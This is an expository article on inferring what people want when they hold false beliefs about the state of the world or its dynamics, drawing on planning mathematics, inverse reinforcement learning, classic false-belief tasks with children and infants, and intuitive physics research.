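# Inferring what people want when they are wrong about how the world works

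## False beliefs about the state of the world and about how it works

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. Nobody can observe another person's desires directly, so observers have to infer them from behaviour. This inference fails if it leaves out the person's mistakes. For example, a man who goes to an empty cupboard to fetch coffee wants coffee and wrongly believes the cupboard contains some. An observer who ignored that belief could conclude that he wanted to go to an empty cupboard.

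Psychologists have studied this ability mostly with false beliefs about the current state of the world. In the Sally-Anne test, a child predicts where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. People can also be wrong about how the world works. A driver may see that the road is icy and still brake too late because he expects the tyres to grip. Researchers use a notation from the mathematics of planning to separate the two kinds of mistake precisely.

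### States, dynamics and noisy choice

A Markov decision process describes an agent (a person, an animal or a machine that acts in pursuit of something) in a world that changes step by step. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra build it from four parts in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998). A state is how things are at one moment. The actions are what the agent can do. The dynamics are the rules for how the state changes, where T(s'|s,a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. The reward function R(s,a) expresses what the agent wants as a number, which is negative for things it wants to avoid. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

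Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) point out in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that golf fits the scheme well. The state includes the current hole, the score and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot. The dynamics give the probability of the ball landing in each place, with more uncertainty for difficult shots. Each stroke costs 1.

Planning means looking ahead. The usual measure of an action's worth is Q(s,a), the reward the agent gets now plus the average worth of the states that may follow:

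Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

The sum is over all possible next states s'. V(s') is the value of the next state if the agent acts well from then on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula depends on T, so agents with different beliefs about the dynamics will generally value the same action differently.

So far the agent always knows what state it is in. The partially observable version drops that assumption. The agent receives only observations, which may be incomplete or misleading, and it keeps a belief state b(s), a probability for every state the world might be in. After each action a and observation o it revises the belief:

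b'(s') ∝ O(o|s',a) Σ T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The sum runs over the old states s, and O(o|s',a) is the chance of observing o if the new state is s'. The agent uses the dynamics to predict the new state from its old belief, then gives more weight to the states that fit what it has just seen.

Real people do not always pick the best action available, even by their own estimate. Modellers usually handle this by assuming noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

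P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a))

Under this rule, two actions of equal worth are equally likely, and an action worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes the rule as the most common way to add random error to a model of a purposeful person, and traces it to work by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. Many versions multiply Q by a constant that sets how random the person's choices are, but a constant of 1 is enough here.

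"Better" here means better by the agent's own estimate. The agent computes Q from their beliefs about the state of the world and how it works, but the outcome depends on the actual state and dynamics, so they can follow the rule perfectly and still do badly every time.

### Two ways to be wrong

An agent has a false belief about the state when its T is correct but its b(s) puts most of its weight on states the world is not in. It has a false belief about dynamics when its T is wrong. On the icy road, a driver who has not noticed the ice makes a state error, while a driver who sees it and trusts his brakes anyway makes a dynamics error. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) calls the dynamics a person plans with an internal dynamics model. Its central idea is that behaviour that looks poor under the real dynamics may be close to optimal under the internal ones.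 One of its everyday examples is hitting a tennis ball into the net.

The two kinds of error are defined separately, but in practice a dynamics error tends to produce state errors, because T also appears in the formula for revising beliefs. A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues can illustrate this. A robot is in a corridor of four squares, with the goal on the third, and it does not know which of the other three it is on. Its command to move east works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. After two moves east without seeing the goal, the correct probability that it is on the easternmost square is 0.736. If the robot falsely assumes that its motors never fail, the same two moves raise that probability to 1, even though every observation was accurate.

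### A short path and a long one

In a simple example, a walker wants to reach a goal worth 10 points. The walker loses 2 points by taking a short path along an edge, or 6 points by taking a long path well away from it. A walker who slips off the edge loses 20 points but, to keep the arithmetic simple, climbs back up and still reaches the goal. In fact, nobody ever slips.

A walker who believes that the probability of a slip is p values the short path at 10 − 2 − 20p = 8 − 20p and the long path at 4. The two values are equal at p = 0.2. A walker who thinks a slip is more likely than that will tend to take the long path, which is the right choice given that belief.

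A walker on the same map could instead make a state error. This walker knows that the edge is safe but believes there is a probability q that the short path is blocked today. If a walker who finds it blocked loses the 2 points and gives up, the short path has an expected value of 8 − 10q, and the detour looks better once q passes 0.4.

| What the walker believes | Short path | Long path | Better choice |
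|---|---|---|---|
| Path open, edge safe (the truth) | 8 | 4 | short |
| Path open, slip probability 0.1 | 6 | 4 | short |
| Path open, slip probability 0.2 | 4 | 4 | either |
| Path open, slip probability 0.5 | −2 | 4 | long |
| Edge safe, path blocked with probability 0.9 | −1 | 4 | long |

The last two walkers do the same thing, and both want exactly what a well-informed walker wants.

Consider an observer who watches the walker with p = 0.5 and assumes that the walker knows the real dynamics. The observer values the short path at 8 and the long one at 4, so taking the long path appears to lose the walker 4 points. Noise could explain a single detour, since the choice rule allows one about twice in a hundred trips, but it cannot plausibly explain a habit. Having assumed that the walker's beliefs are correct, the observer can explain the habit only by adjusting the reward function, and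 must infer a liking for the long path worth more than 4 points. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, describe the same error in a case where people avoid a safe shortcut they believe to be dangerous, and a learning system infers that they prefer longer routes. Reddy and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that recover a reward function from behaviour, can learn the wrong rewards if it assumes that the dynamics a person believes in are the real ones.

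The error does harm when someone uses the inferred reward in another setting. Suppose an assistant plans a walk for the same person across a meadow, where there is no edge and the penalties for the two routes are again 2 and 6 points. It will send them the long way, which they would never have chosen. The opposite mistake is worse. If the edge really gave way half the time and the walker thought it safe, they would walk along it, and the observer would have to conclude that their penalty for a slip is less than 8 points instead of 20. An assistant that relied on that conclusion would take risks with the walker's safety that they never agreed to.

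Allowing for false beliefs about the state of the world helps the observer only a little. The observer might guess that the walker thinks the short path is blocked, and would then predict that the walker will switch to it as soon as they see that it is open. But the walker sees the open path and goes the long way anyway, so the observer again concludes that the walker likes long walks.

A detour may also look puzzling because the observer is wrong about the dynamics. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) describes someone posting a letter in front of an observer who has never heard of a postal service. Speculating about the poster's beliefs won't explain the act, because the observer doesn't know what happens to letters in boxes. The two-path example rules this reading out by stipulating that the edge is safe and that the observer knows it, but real observers have no such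 guarantee.

### Writing an unknown rule as a hidden fact

A reader who knows the mathematics may object that the distinction is only a choice of notation, because any unknown rule can be treated as a hidden, unchanging part of the state. A false belief about dynamics then becomes a false belief about the state, which the older theory already covers.

The construction is standard and it works. In the two-path example the unknown rule comes down to one number, the chance of a slip. Call it θ and define a larger state (s,θ), which records where the walker is and how slippery the edge is. The larger world has these dynamics:

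T⁺(s',θ' | s,θ,a) = T_θ(s'|s,a) if θ' = θ, and 0 otherwise

Everyone agrees on T⁺, which determines what happens next once the place and the slipperiness are fixed. The frightened walker now understands the dynamics perfectly but has a false belief b(s,θ) about a hidden feature of the world. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) traces this idea back to control theory in the 1960s. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) gives the form that planners use, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. In this form, the state includes the agent's record of what it has seen so far, and the agent predicts the next step by averaging over all the dynamics it still considers possible, weighted by how probable its record makes them.

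So the objection is mathematically correct, which means that describing people who are wrong about rules takes no new kind of theory. A model that infers beliefs about hidden states can also infer beliefs about rules, if its designers include the rules among the things a person may be wrong about. Usually they don't. For example, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models how observers interpret the behavior of a student looking for lunch among food trucks. The model considers different possibilities for the student's tastes and his initial beliefs about which truck is parked where, but it keeps how walking works fixed. Adding rules also takes a lot of computation. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count the combinations of physical state and belief that a Bayes-adaptive planner can reach, and in a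 world of five states where any state can follow any other, there are about 9.8 million at ten steps ahead.

Even after the rewriting, the two errors behave differently, and this matters to anyone trying to infer what a person wants. People can correct most state errors by looking. The student in the food-truck study walks round a building, sees that the truck there is not the one he hoped for, and turns back. The walker, by contrast, can't see the probability of slipping and has to estimate it from outcomes. In the simplest Bayesian scheme, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues set out, the estimate is a ratio of counts. Suppose the walker's fear has the same weight as having seen five slips in ten crossings. After n safe crossings, the estimate is 5/(10 + n), so 16 safe crossings are needed to bring it below 0.2. If the fear has the weight of fifty slips in a hundred crossings, 151 are needed.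 This walker also avoids the edge, and so rarely makes the crossings that would correct the belief.

A person who is unsure of a rule may also act differently from one who is certain of a wrong rule. A Bayes-adaptive planner represents its uncertainty and will sometimes accept a lower expected reward now in order to learn. Suppose a walker thinks it equally likely that the edge is safe and that it gives way half the time. For a single trip, the long path is better, with an expected value of 4 against 3. Over three trips, trying the edge first and then going by the result is worth 12.75, against 12 for always taking the long path, so this walker should experiment. A walker who is certain that the edge gives way half the time has no reason to experiment, however many trips remain. Reddy and colleagues model people who are certain in this way, whose internal dynamics stay fixed while someone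 observes them. They consider this reasonable for a person who has had some practice with a system and still finds it unintuitive.

The boundary between false beliefs about the state of the world and false beliefs about how it works is not sharp. Some states are hard to inspect, such as an illness without symptoms, and some rules can be learned from a single try, such as whether a door opens inwards. Telling people something can also change their beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues used a few lines of text to shift their participants' beliefs about a slippery cliff edge.

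The two kinds of error also differ in how many situations they affect. In their 2009 sketch of how beliefs arise, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum separate general world knowledge, which a person carries from one situation to the next, from the beliefs the person forms afresh in each. A false belief that a path is blocked today affects only that path on that day, while a false belief that edges are treacherous affects what the walker does at every quay and ridge, whatever they want there. Reddy and colleagues build into their method the assumption that beliefs about how the world works carry over between tasks. Each task in their model has its own Q, because the rewards differ, but all the tasks share one internal T.

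## The classic false-belief tasks, from 1978 to the infant studies

Research on how observers allow for other people's mistakes grew out of a 1978 article, "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?", in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff argued that it does. Their chimpanzees could identify the solution to a problem that someone else faced, which Premack and Woodruff took as evidence that the animals recognised that individual's goal. Phillips and Norby recount in *Factive Theory of Mind* that Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett, Gilbert Harman and Zenon Pylyshyn replied that this was not enough, because a chimpanzee that knows which solutions go with which problems can choose correctly without considering what anyone else wants.

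The objection applies whenever the person being observed is well informed. Suppose a girl's marble is in a basket, and a child predicts that she will look for it there. The child may have worked out what the girl believes, or may just have reported where the marble is. Both methods give the same answer when the girl's belief is true, so the critics proposed tests in which the person's belief is false.

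Psychologists adopted the proposal widely. In 2018, an informal search by Phillips and Norby found more than 8,000 papers that mention a false-belief task or test. Phillips and Norby think the field drew too narrow a lesson, because an observer's own knowledge is also a bad guide to what someone will do if that person knows less but has no false belief. In one of their examples, free-ranging rhesus macaques could steal a grape from either of two boxes, one with a lid that jingled and one with a silent lid. When the experimenter had his head between his knees, 12 of 14 monkeys went for the silent box. When he was looking straight at them, 11 of 16 went for the noisy one. The monkeys seem to have kept track of what the man could notice, even though nobody in the experiment had a false belief.

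### Maxi, Sally and the plaster box

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner ran the first well-known version of the false-belief task with children in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother then moves it to another cupboard. The child being tested says where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith adapted the story in 1985 into the Sally-Anne test, which they acted out with dolls:

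1. The experimenter introduces the two dolls and checks that the child can name them.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
3. Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in her box.
4. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?"

The child passes by choosing the basket. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith tested 61 children. Of the 27 without a diagnosis, 23 passed (85%). So did 12 of the 14 with Down syndrome (86%), but only 4 of the 20 autistic children passed (20%). Because the children with Down syndrome did so well, a general learning difficulty is an unlikely explanation of the autistic children's answers, and the researchers suggested a specific difficulty with theory of mind. Later evidence has weakened that suggestion. In a dissertation reviewing this evidence, Zimmer notes that in every such study some autistic children passed,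 and that autistic adults often do as well as other adults when asked directly about mental states.

Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer introduced a task in 1987 in which a child sees a familiar container, says what is probably in it, and then finds something else inside. Unlike tasks in which an object is moved, this one relies on misleading packaging. *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children* (Asakura and Inui, 2016) describes a version with a box for sticking plasters that holds a plastic pig. The experimenter closes the box, brings out a toy boy called Peter, who has never looked inside, and asks what Peter thinks is in it. Children get credit for answering "plasters" only if they also correctly say what such boxes usually hold and what this one really holds. In a related task, the child handles a sponge that looks like a rock, discovers what it is, and says what somebody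 who has only seen it will think it is.

Wellman, Cross and Watson pooled the results of such tasks in a 2001 meta-analysis. In *Theory of Mind*, Wellman (2024) writes that children everywhere move from below chance to above chance, typically in the preschool years, though somewhat earlier in some communities than in others. A child who did not follow the story and guessed between two places would be right half the time. The youngest children do worse because they consistently name the place where the toy really is.

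Children come to understand false belief partway through a longer sequence of learning about minds. In studies of several hundred preschoolers in North America and Europe, children first understood that people can want different things, then that people can hold different opinions, then that a person can be ignorant of a fact, then that a person can be wrong about it, and finally that people can hide what they feel. Children in China, Japan and Singapore understand ignorance before differences of opinion, but they too understand desires and ignorance before false belief.

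### Why three-year-olds fail

One explanation is that three-year-olds understand that people act on what they want, but do not yet understand that a belief can misrepresent the world. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer argued for this conceptual deficit in 1987. A rival explanation is that the children have the concept but the task overloads them, because they have to follow a story, remember two locations and hold back the obvious answer. Wahl and Spada built a computer model in 2000 in which failures come from limited processing capacity. Wellman accepts that several features of the tasks make them easier or harder, but the same progression from wrong to right answers appears regardless. Overload alone also does not explain why children err so consistently in one direction.

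The pull of the child's own knowledge does explain the direction. Asakura and Inui put it into a formula. In their model a child who reasons about Peter can go wrong in two ways: by assuming that Peter has seen inside the box because the child has, or by copying the child's own belief straight into Peter's head. Let π_V be the probability of avoiding the first error and π_B the probability of avoiding the second. Leaving aside small slips of memory and the like, the probability of a correct answer is

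π_FB ≈ π_B × π_V

π_B corresponds to understanding that opinions differ and π_V to understanding that people can be ignorant, so other tasks can measure the two factors separately. If 80% of a group pass a task about differing opinions and 70% pass a task about ignorance, about 56% should pass the false-belief task. Asakura and Inui report that the formula fits several sets of data from preschool children well. But these data are group averages, and a formula can match them without describing how any one child thinks.

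Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Intuitive Theories of Mind*, return to the idea of a missing concept and ask how a sensible learner could acquire it. They compare two causal models of Sally. In the simpler one her belief always matches the world. In the richer one her belief depends on what she has seen: if she missed the move, she goes on believing what she believed before, unless she has learnt of the move in some other way, which happens with probability γ. Both models include a probability ε that Sally wants something other than her toy, in which case she is equally likely to go to either place. The probability that she returns to the basket is then

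- simpler model: ε/2
- richer model: (1 − ε)(1 − γ) + ε/2

In Goodman and colleagues' settings, ε averages 1/11 and γ averages 1/6. With those values, Sally has about a 5% chance of going to the basket under the simpler model and about an 80% chance under the richer one. Seeing her go there multiplies the odds in favour of the richer model by about 18. Seeing her go straight to the box instead would shift the odds towards the simpler model by a factor of only about 5, because the richer model allows for somebody having told her.

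A learner should therefore abandon the simpler model soon after seeing clear cases. Children take much longer, and Goodman and colleagues suggest that this is because clear cases are rare. They simulated a child whose experience comes in batches of 27 episodes. In 20 of them the person sees where the thing is, in six the person does not see but goes to the right place anyway (as parents often seem to), and in only one does the person act on a false belief. After the first batch the simpler model still scores better, because the richer one is penalized for its extra parameter, but the richer model scores better after more batches. The proportions are assumptions, and Goodman and colleagues say that someone would have to measure what children really see.

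They also tested 49 children between three and nearly five at a science museum. Each child heard two picture-book stories, one in which the character goes back to the original place and one in which the character goes straight to the new place. Before each ending, the child predicted where the character would look, and afterwards explained why the character looked there. Four children failed a memory check. Of the rest, 15 predicted the new place both times, 20 predicted the original place both times, and 10 changed their prediction between stories. All ten changed after an ending that had surprised them, and all moved from the simpler model's prediction to the richer one's. They were also about three months older on average than the children who stayed with the simpler prediction, which suggests they were close to the transition and not just flustered. Ten children is a small group, but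 the model predicts this one-way movement.

The children's explanations bear more directly on how people infer desires. In the standard task, the child knows what Sally wants and predicts what she will do. To explain an action, the child must instead infer what Sally wanted or believed from what she did. A child with the simpler model cannot say that Sally was mistaken, so the child can only revise what she wanted. One child who had expected Sally to go to the box explained her trip to the basket with "well, that's where she wants to look". Children who made the simpler prediction explained actions by desires significantly more often than those who made the richer one, who tended to mention what the character believed or had seen. The observer of the frightened walker made the same error when he concluded that the walker liked long paths.

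Evidence from deaf children supports the view that experience matters. Wellman reports that deaf children of hearing parents often reach these milestones only in adolescence, though in the same order as other children, and he attributes the delay to missing out on talk about thoughts and feelings. This pattern fits a lack of evidence to learn from better than it fits slow maturation of memory and attention. But it does not rule out the other explanations, because a child could learn the concept from experience and still have to suppress their own knowledge every time they use it.

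### What infants know

Infants cannot answer a question about Sally, so researchers measure their gaze instead. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor whose toy had moved while she was away. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes how the infants looked for less time when the actor searched where she had left the toy than when she searched where it now was. Researchers usually treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seemed to expect her to act on her false belief, more than two years before most children pass the spoken test. Some researchers think the infants predicted her action without attributing a belief to her, by using something simpler such as a rule about behaviour or an association.

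In a second kind of experiment, an eye-tracker records where a child looks just before someone acts. Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where a mistaken person was about to search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, twice failed to reproduce this result, first with 48 two- to three-year-olds and then with 78 children aged 25 months in a preregistered study. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could with 160 children, using the original films and working with two of the original authors. They found no evidence that the children anticipated the action at all. *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction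 in a modified A-not-B task* reports a smaller study of 18-month-olds, in which 7 of 22 looked first to the place that matched the actor's false belief, which is no better than chance.

Several of these attempts failed before the false belief was introduced. Many children did not anticipate the person's action even in the warm-up films, where the person knows everything and the child only has to understand the goal. If a child doesn't anticipate the action of a well-informed person, we can't infer anything about the child's understanding of false beliefs from the same failure with a mistaken person. The failures therefore show that the method is unreliable. This removes much of the evidence that infants understand false beliefs, but it doesn't show that they lack this understanding.

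ManyBabies 2, a consortium that includes both the researchers who ran the original studies and their critics, set out to build a better method, starting with an easier distinction. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report the first results, from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. Zimmer, one of the team, reprints the full manuscript. In the films, one animated character chases another through an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The one being chased hides in one box and then switches to the other. The chaser either watches all of this or is out of the room. When the chaser enters the tunnel, the picture freezes for four seconds and an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer watches.

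Adults behaved as expected. They spent an estimated 58% of their looking time on the exit next to the occupied box when the chaser knew where to go, and about 38% when the chaser did not. Toddlers showed the reverse pattern, spending about 56% of their looking time on that exit when the chaser knew and 66% when the chaser was ignorant. The Bayes factor for this difference, which measures how much more probable the data are if the difference is real, was 21, but for the toddlers' first looks it was only 2.4. A bias toward their own knowledge could explain why toddlers watched the correct exit in both conditions, but not why they watched it more when the chaser was ignorant. The chaser was also away for longer in that condition, and Zimmer thinks a plausible cause is either this or the general difficulty of the films. The team had warned in advance that a negative result would not prove that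 toddlers cannot tell knowledge from ignorance. The study did not test false beliefs, but the consortium plans to do so with the same films.

Other measures still produce positive results. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reports that toddlers judged characters by their intentions even when a character's false belief about a toy's location kept the action from doing any good. If that holds up, toddlers can infer what someone wants from an action that went wrong. But many early findings have failed to replicate in larger samples, so it would be unwise to rely on this one yet. Wellman says most researchers still think children acquire theory of mind in the preschool years.

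### What the character gets wrong

Across forty years of these experiments the characters make very similar mistakes.

| Task | What the character gets wrong | Kind of fact | What the character understands correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxi (1983) | which cupboard holds the chocolate | location | things stay where people put them unless somebody moves them |
| Sally-Anne (1985) | whether the marble is in the basket | location | the same |
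| Plaster box | what is inside | contents | packaging usually matches what it holds |
| Sponge that looks like a rock | what the object is | identity | things are usually what they look like |
| Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) | where the toy is | location | things stay where people put them unless somebody moves them |
| ManyBabies 2 (2025) | nothing, but may not know which box is occupied | location | the tunnel leads to both boxes |

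Every entry in the second column is a fact about the state of the world, and one look would correct the character's belief about it. The characters have no false beliefs about dynamics. Sally knows that marbles do not move by themselves and that reaching into a basket is a way to get what is in it. Some infant studies come closer to testing false beliefs about dynamics by giving the character a false belief about an object's hidden property. But the tasks that established the field's reputation, which large language models now routinely pass in written form, do not involve false beliefs about how the world works.

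The critics' 1978 argument applies here too, because Sally and the child watching her agree about how marbles and baskets work. The child may have attributed that understanding to Sally, or may have relied on their own understanding without considering hers. Either way, the child predicts that Sally will look in the basket. To tell these two possibilities apart, an experimenter would need a character who can see where the marble is but is wrong about what will happen when she reaches for it.

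## Misconceptions about how things work, and whether people attribute them to others

Adults often misjudge what will happen next even when they can see exactly how things are now. In 1980, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, asked students to predict the path of a ball that has just left a curved tube. The ball travels in a straight line, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33% of students expected the ball to keep curving after it left a C-shaped tube, and 51% expected this for a spiral one. When a ball was whirling on a string that broke, 30% expected a curved path. Many of the students who were wrong had completed a physics course.

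A student who makes this mistake knows the ball's current state but is wrong about how it will move next. The researchers described the wrong rule as a belief in impetus, an idea from medieval physics. In this theory, a moving body acquires an impetus that keeps it going and gradually runs out, so a ball leaving a curved tube would keep curving because its impetus is curved. If people really hold this belief, an observer can use it to interpret their actions, because it leads to specific errors. Someone who believed in impetus would put a net too far round the bend every time, and an observer who knew that could still tell that she wanted to catch the ball.

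In 1981, Caramazza, McCloskey and Green showed students drawings of a ball swinging on a cord and asked them to draw its path if the cord were cut at various points. At the bottom of the swing the ball is moving sideways, so it falls in a forward curve, while at either end it is momentarily still and drops straight down. Donley and Ashcraft (1992), in *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom*, report that 75% of the students got the problem wrong. The impetus belief predicts that the ball will follow its old arc a little further and then drop, but only 11% of the students gave that answer, according to Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*. Most of the others who got it wrong must have used some other rule, or made one up on the spot.

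The wording of a question can also produce errors. Donley and Ashcraft criticise a 1982 study that told students to draw "one or more arrows" for the forces on a tossed coin, when the correct number was one. In their own tests of 156 students, physics courses corrected some misconceptions, though the improvement varied with the problem and the group.

### Roughly correct laws plus noise

People who cannot draw the path of a falling ball are often good at catching one. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, explain this skill with an intuitive physics engine, a mental simulator that resembles the physics software in a video game. It starts from the scene as the person perceives it and moves it forward in small steps, using approximately correct laws:

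s_{t+1} ~ Φ(s_t)

The simulator Φ serves as T, and its output is partly random because the person is unsure exactly where things are and how fast they are moving, and each simulated step or collision adds a little more error. Running the simulator several times therefore gives a range of possible futures. In one experiment, people judged whether a ball would go through a hole, and the best estimate was that they ran two to four simulations per decision.

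So few simulations leave a lot to chance. Suppose 70% of a person's simulations send the ball through the hole, and she runs three and answers with the majority. About 22% of the time, she will wrongly say that the ball misses. Someone with a false rule would give the same wrong answer every time.

Random error can also produce systematic mistakes. People judge some stable block towers to be unstable because a small shift in almost any block would bring them down, and a person who is unsure of the blocks' exact positions will simulate such shifts. People also identify the heavier of two colliding objects more reliably when the collision is bouncy, although the speeds alone are enough to work out the answer in either case. Psychologists once took this as evidence that people used a wrong rule, but a person who applied the correct laws and saw the speeds imprecisely would make similar errors,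 because objects move more slowly after a less bouncy collision and slow speeds are harder to tell apart.

Smith, Battaglia and Vul compared the same students' drawings and actions. In one computer task, students moved a bucket to catch a pendulum ball after a knife cut its cord at a marked place. In another, they chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would fall into a fixed bucket. Neither task showed the ball falling. Each student did 48 versions of each task five times, then drew the ball's path on four paper diagrams based on those from 1981.

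In the catching and releasing tasks, the students' average responses correlated at 0.988 and 0.998 with a model that combines Newton's laws with noise. The students made systematic errors, such as placing the bucket too near the centre of the screen, but the model made much the same ones. It fitted 24 of the 32 students better than any rival model. When the students drew the paths on paper, only seven of the 32 were roughly correct, and none drew a path consistent with impetus theory.

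The diagrams also differed from the computer tasks in showing a still pendulum. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories in the presence and absence of motion*, had found that adults recognise the correct path out of a curved tube more often when they watch the ball move. Smith, Battaglia and Vul therefore had 67 more students draw the path on a screen, about half of them after watching the pendulum swing. Watching changed the drawings only because the students could see how fast the ball was going, not because they switched to better physics.

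Neither account covers all the errors.

| Error | Belief in impetus | Noisy simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a ball to curve after it leaves a curved tube | explains it | does not |
| Drawing the wrong path for a pendulum ball | explains the answers of 11% of students in 1981 and none in the later study | does not |
| Placing the bucket too near the centre of the screen | does not | explains it |
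| Judging a stable tower to be unstable | does not | explains it |
| Misjudging which object is heavier after a dull collision | does not | explains it |
| Giving too much importance to weight and too little to distance on a balance beam | does not | does not |

Smith, Hamrick and colleagues attribute the errors that simulation cannot explain to reasoning with explicit rules, a separate process that people tend to use for diagrams and abstract questions. If they are right, an observer inferring someone's goal should be wary of relying on what that person says about physics. Suppose a woman cuts the cord when the ball is 1.25 metres above the floor and moving sideways at 1 metre per second. The ball falls for half a second and lands in a bucket half a metre further on. She had earlier drawn a similar ball falling straight down. An observer who took the drawing to show her internal dynamics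 model would conclude that she was aiming half a metre short of the bucket.

The results don't rule out that people sometimes act on false beliefs about dynamics. The impetus model best fit five of the 32 students when they caught and released the ball. The model that fit best overall also has an adjustable strength of gravity, because students cannot tell how far away a pendulum on a screen is meant to be. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues accept that the simulator may be wrong about principles that people rarely encounter. Practice with thrown balls is also limited help to a beginner steering an unfamiliar machine, such as the simulated user who ignores inertia in Reddy, Dragan and Levine's study.

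### Silent cups and steep hills

Infants seem to take into account what a person can see when guessing what that person wants. *Attributing false beliefs about non-obvious properties at 18 months* (Scott, Baillargeon and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which a woman repeatedly reached for a cylinder and ignored a block. Infants aged twelve and a half months looked longer when she later reached for the block, as if they had concluded that she preferred the cylinder. When a screen had hidden the block from her, they looked about equally long whichever object she reached for. The infants seemed to allow for the fact that choosing the only object in view is poor evidence of a preference.

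Scott and colleagues studied a false belief about what an object does, which is closer to a false belief about dynamics. An experimenter had a red cup with marbles in it. An identical but empty red cup and a green cup with marbles sat on the table. The experimenter shook all three cups while an 18-month-old watched. Then a woman who hadn't seen this sat down, and the experimenter rattled the first red cup and asked her, "Can you do it?" The woman should wrongly expect the empty red cup to rattle too, because it looks the same.

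The 36 infants behaved as if they expected her to make that mistake. On average they looked for 23.3 seconds when she took the green cup, which really rattled, and for 13.6 seconds when she took the silent red one. When she had watched the demonstration, the pattern reversed, with 13.5 seconds for the green cup and 20.6 for the red.

Infants could produce these results without thinking about beliefs if they expected an ignorant person to choose whatever matches the experimenter's cup. Scott and colleagues ruled this out with 32 more infants. This time the woman watched the demonstration, and after she left, the experimenter poured the marbles from the green cup into the red one. Based on her outdated belief, she should have chosen the green cup, and the infants looked longer when she took the red one (23.1 seconds against 16.0). Each average comes from only eight or nine infants, and many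 early findings in this field have failed to replicate.

The woman is wrong only about which cup has the marbles, even though her belief that a cup will rattle does predict what an action will lead to. She and the infant share the relevant rule, that a cup rattles when shaken if there are marbles in it. The contents are a hidden fact like the slipperiness of the cliff edge, except that one shake would reveal them. The infant presumably also shares the generalisation that misled her, that things that look alike behave alike.

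Transparent cups would turn this into a test of false beliefs about dynamics. Suppose the woman could see the marbles but believed that redness makes a cup rattle. She would pick up the empty red cup knowing it was empty. An infant who assumed that she understood rattles would have to conclude that she did not want to make a noise.

In *Which Penguin Is This?*, Scott and Baillargeon (2009) tested whether infants in the same age group attribute false beliefs about identity to others. A woman regularly hid her key in a toy penguin that came apart, while a second penguin was one solid piece. In the test, someone had already assembled the first penguin and put it under a transparent cover, with the second under an opaque one. The infants looked longer when she reached for the transparent cover, as if they expected her to mistake the penguin she could see for the solid one. She knows that one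 penguin opens and the other does not, so her mistake is only about which is which.

Scott and colleagues cite other evidence suggesting that infants from six months onwards assume by default that other people share their background knowledge. For example, once infants learn that a wide object will not fit into a narrow container, they expect other people to know it too. The cup experiment relies on this tendency, because the infants have to assume that the woman generalises as they do. The assumption is sensible for containers, but it would mislead an infant watching someone who has the rule wrong.

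The same problem arises when observers infer how much someone wants a thing from the effort they put in. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues write the usual calculation as

U(a,s) = R(s) − C(a)

where U is the overall value to the agent, R(s) the reward of reaching state s and C(a) the cost of action a. They describe a study in which infants watched a character climb a steep hill for one goal but only a shallow hill for another, and inferred that the character valued the first goal more. The cost that matters here is the one the character expects. If a climb costs 5 and the character thinks it costs 1, setting off shows only that the goal is worth more than 1. An observer who uses the real cost will conclude that it is worth more than 5. In the study, the character and the infant could see the same hills, so there was no reason for the two costs to differ.

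### Using a rule one rejects

Adults need some effort to track even a false belief about an object's location. In *Is belief reasoning automatic?*, adults took longer to answer questions about where a person thought an object was than about where it really was. The difference disappeared when the experimenters told them to track the person's belief. Edwards and Low (2019) cite several studies in which adults struggled to set aside their own view when judging what others believe.

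A false belief about dynamics should be even harder to attribute to someone. An observer predicting what Sally will do only has to change one fact, the marble's location, and can rely on their own understanding of the world for everything else. If the other person believes in impetus, the observer has to change that understanding. The observer still expects the ball to go straight, but has to work out what the other person expects from a rule the observer rejects.

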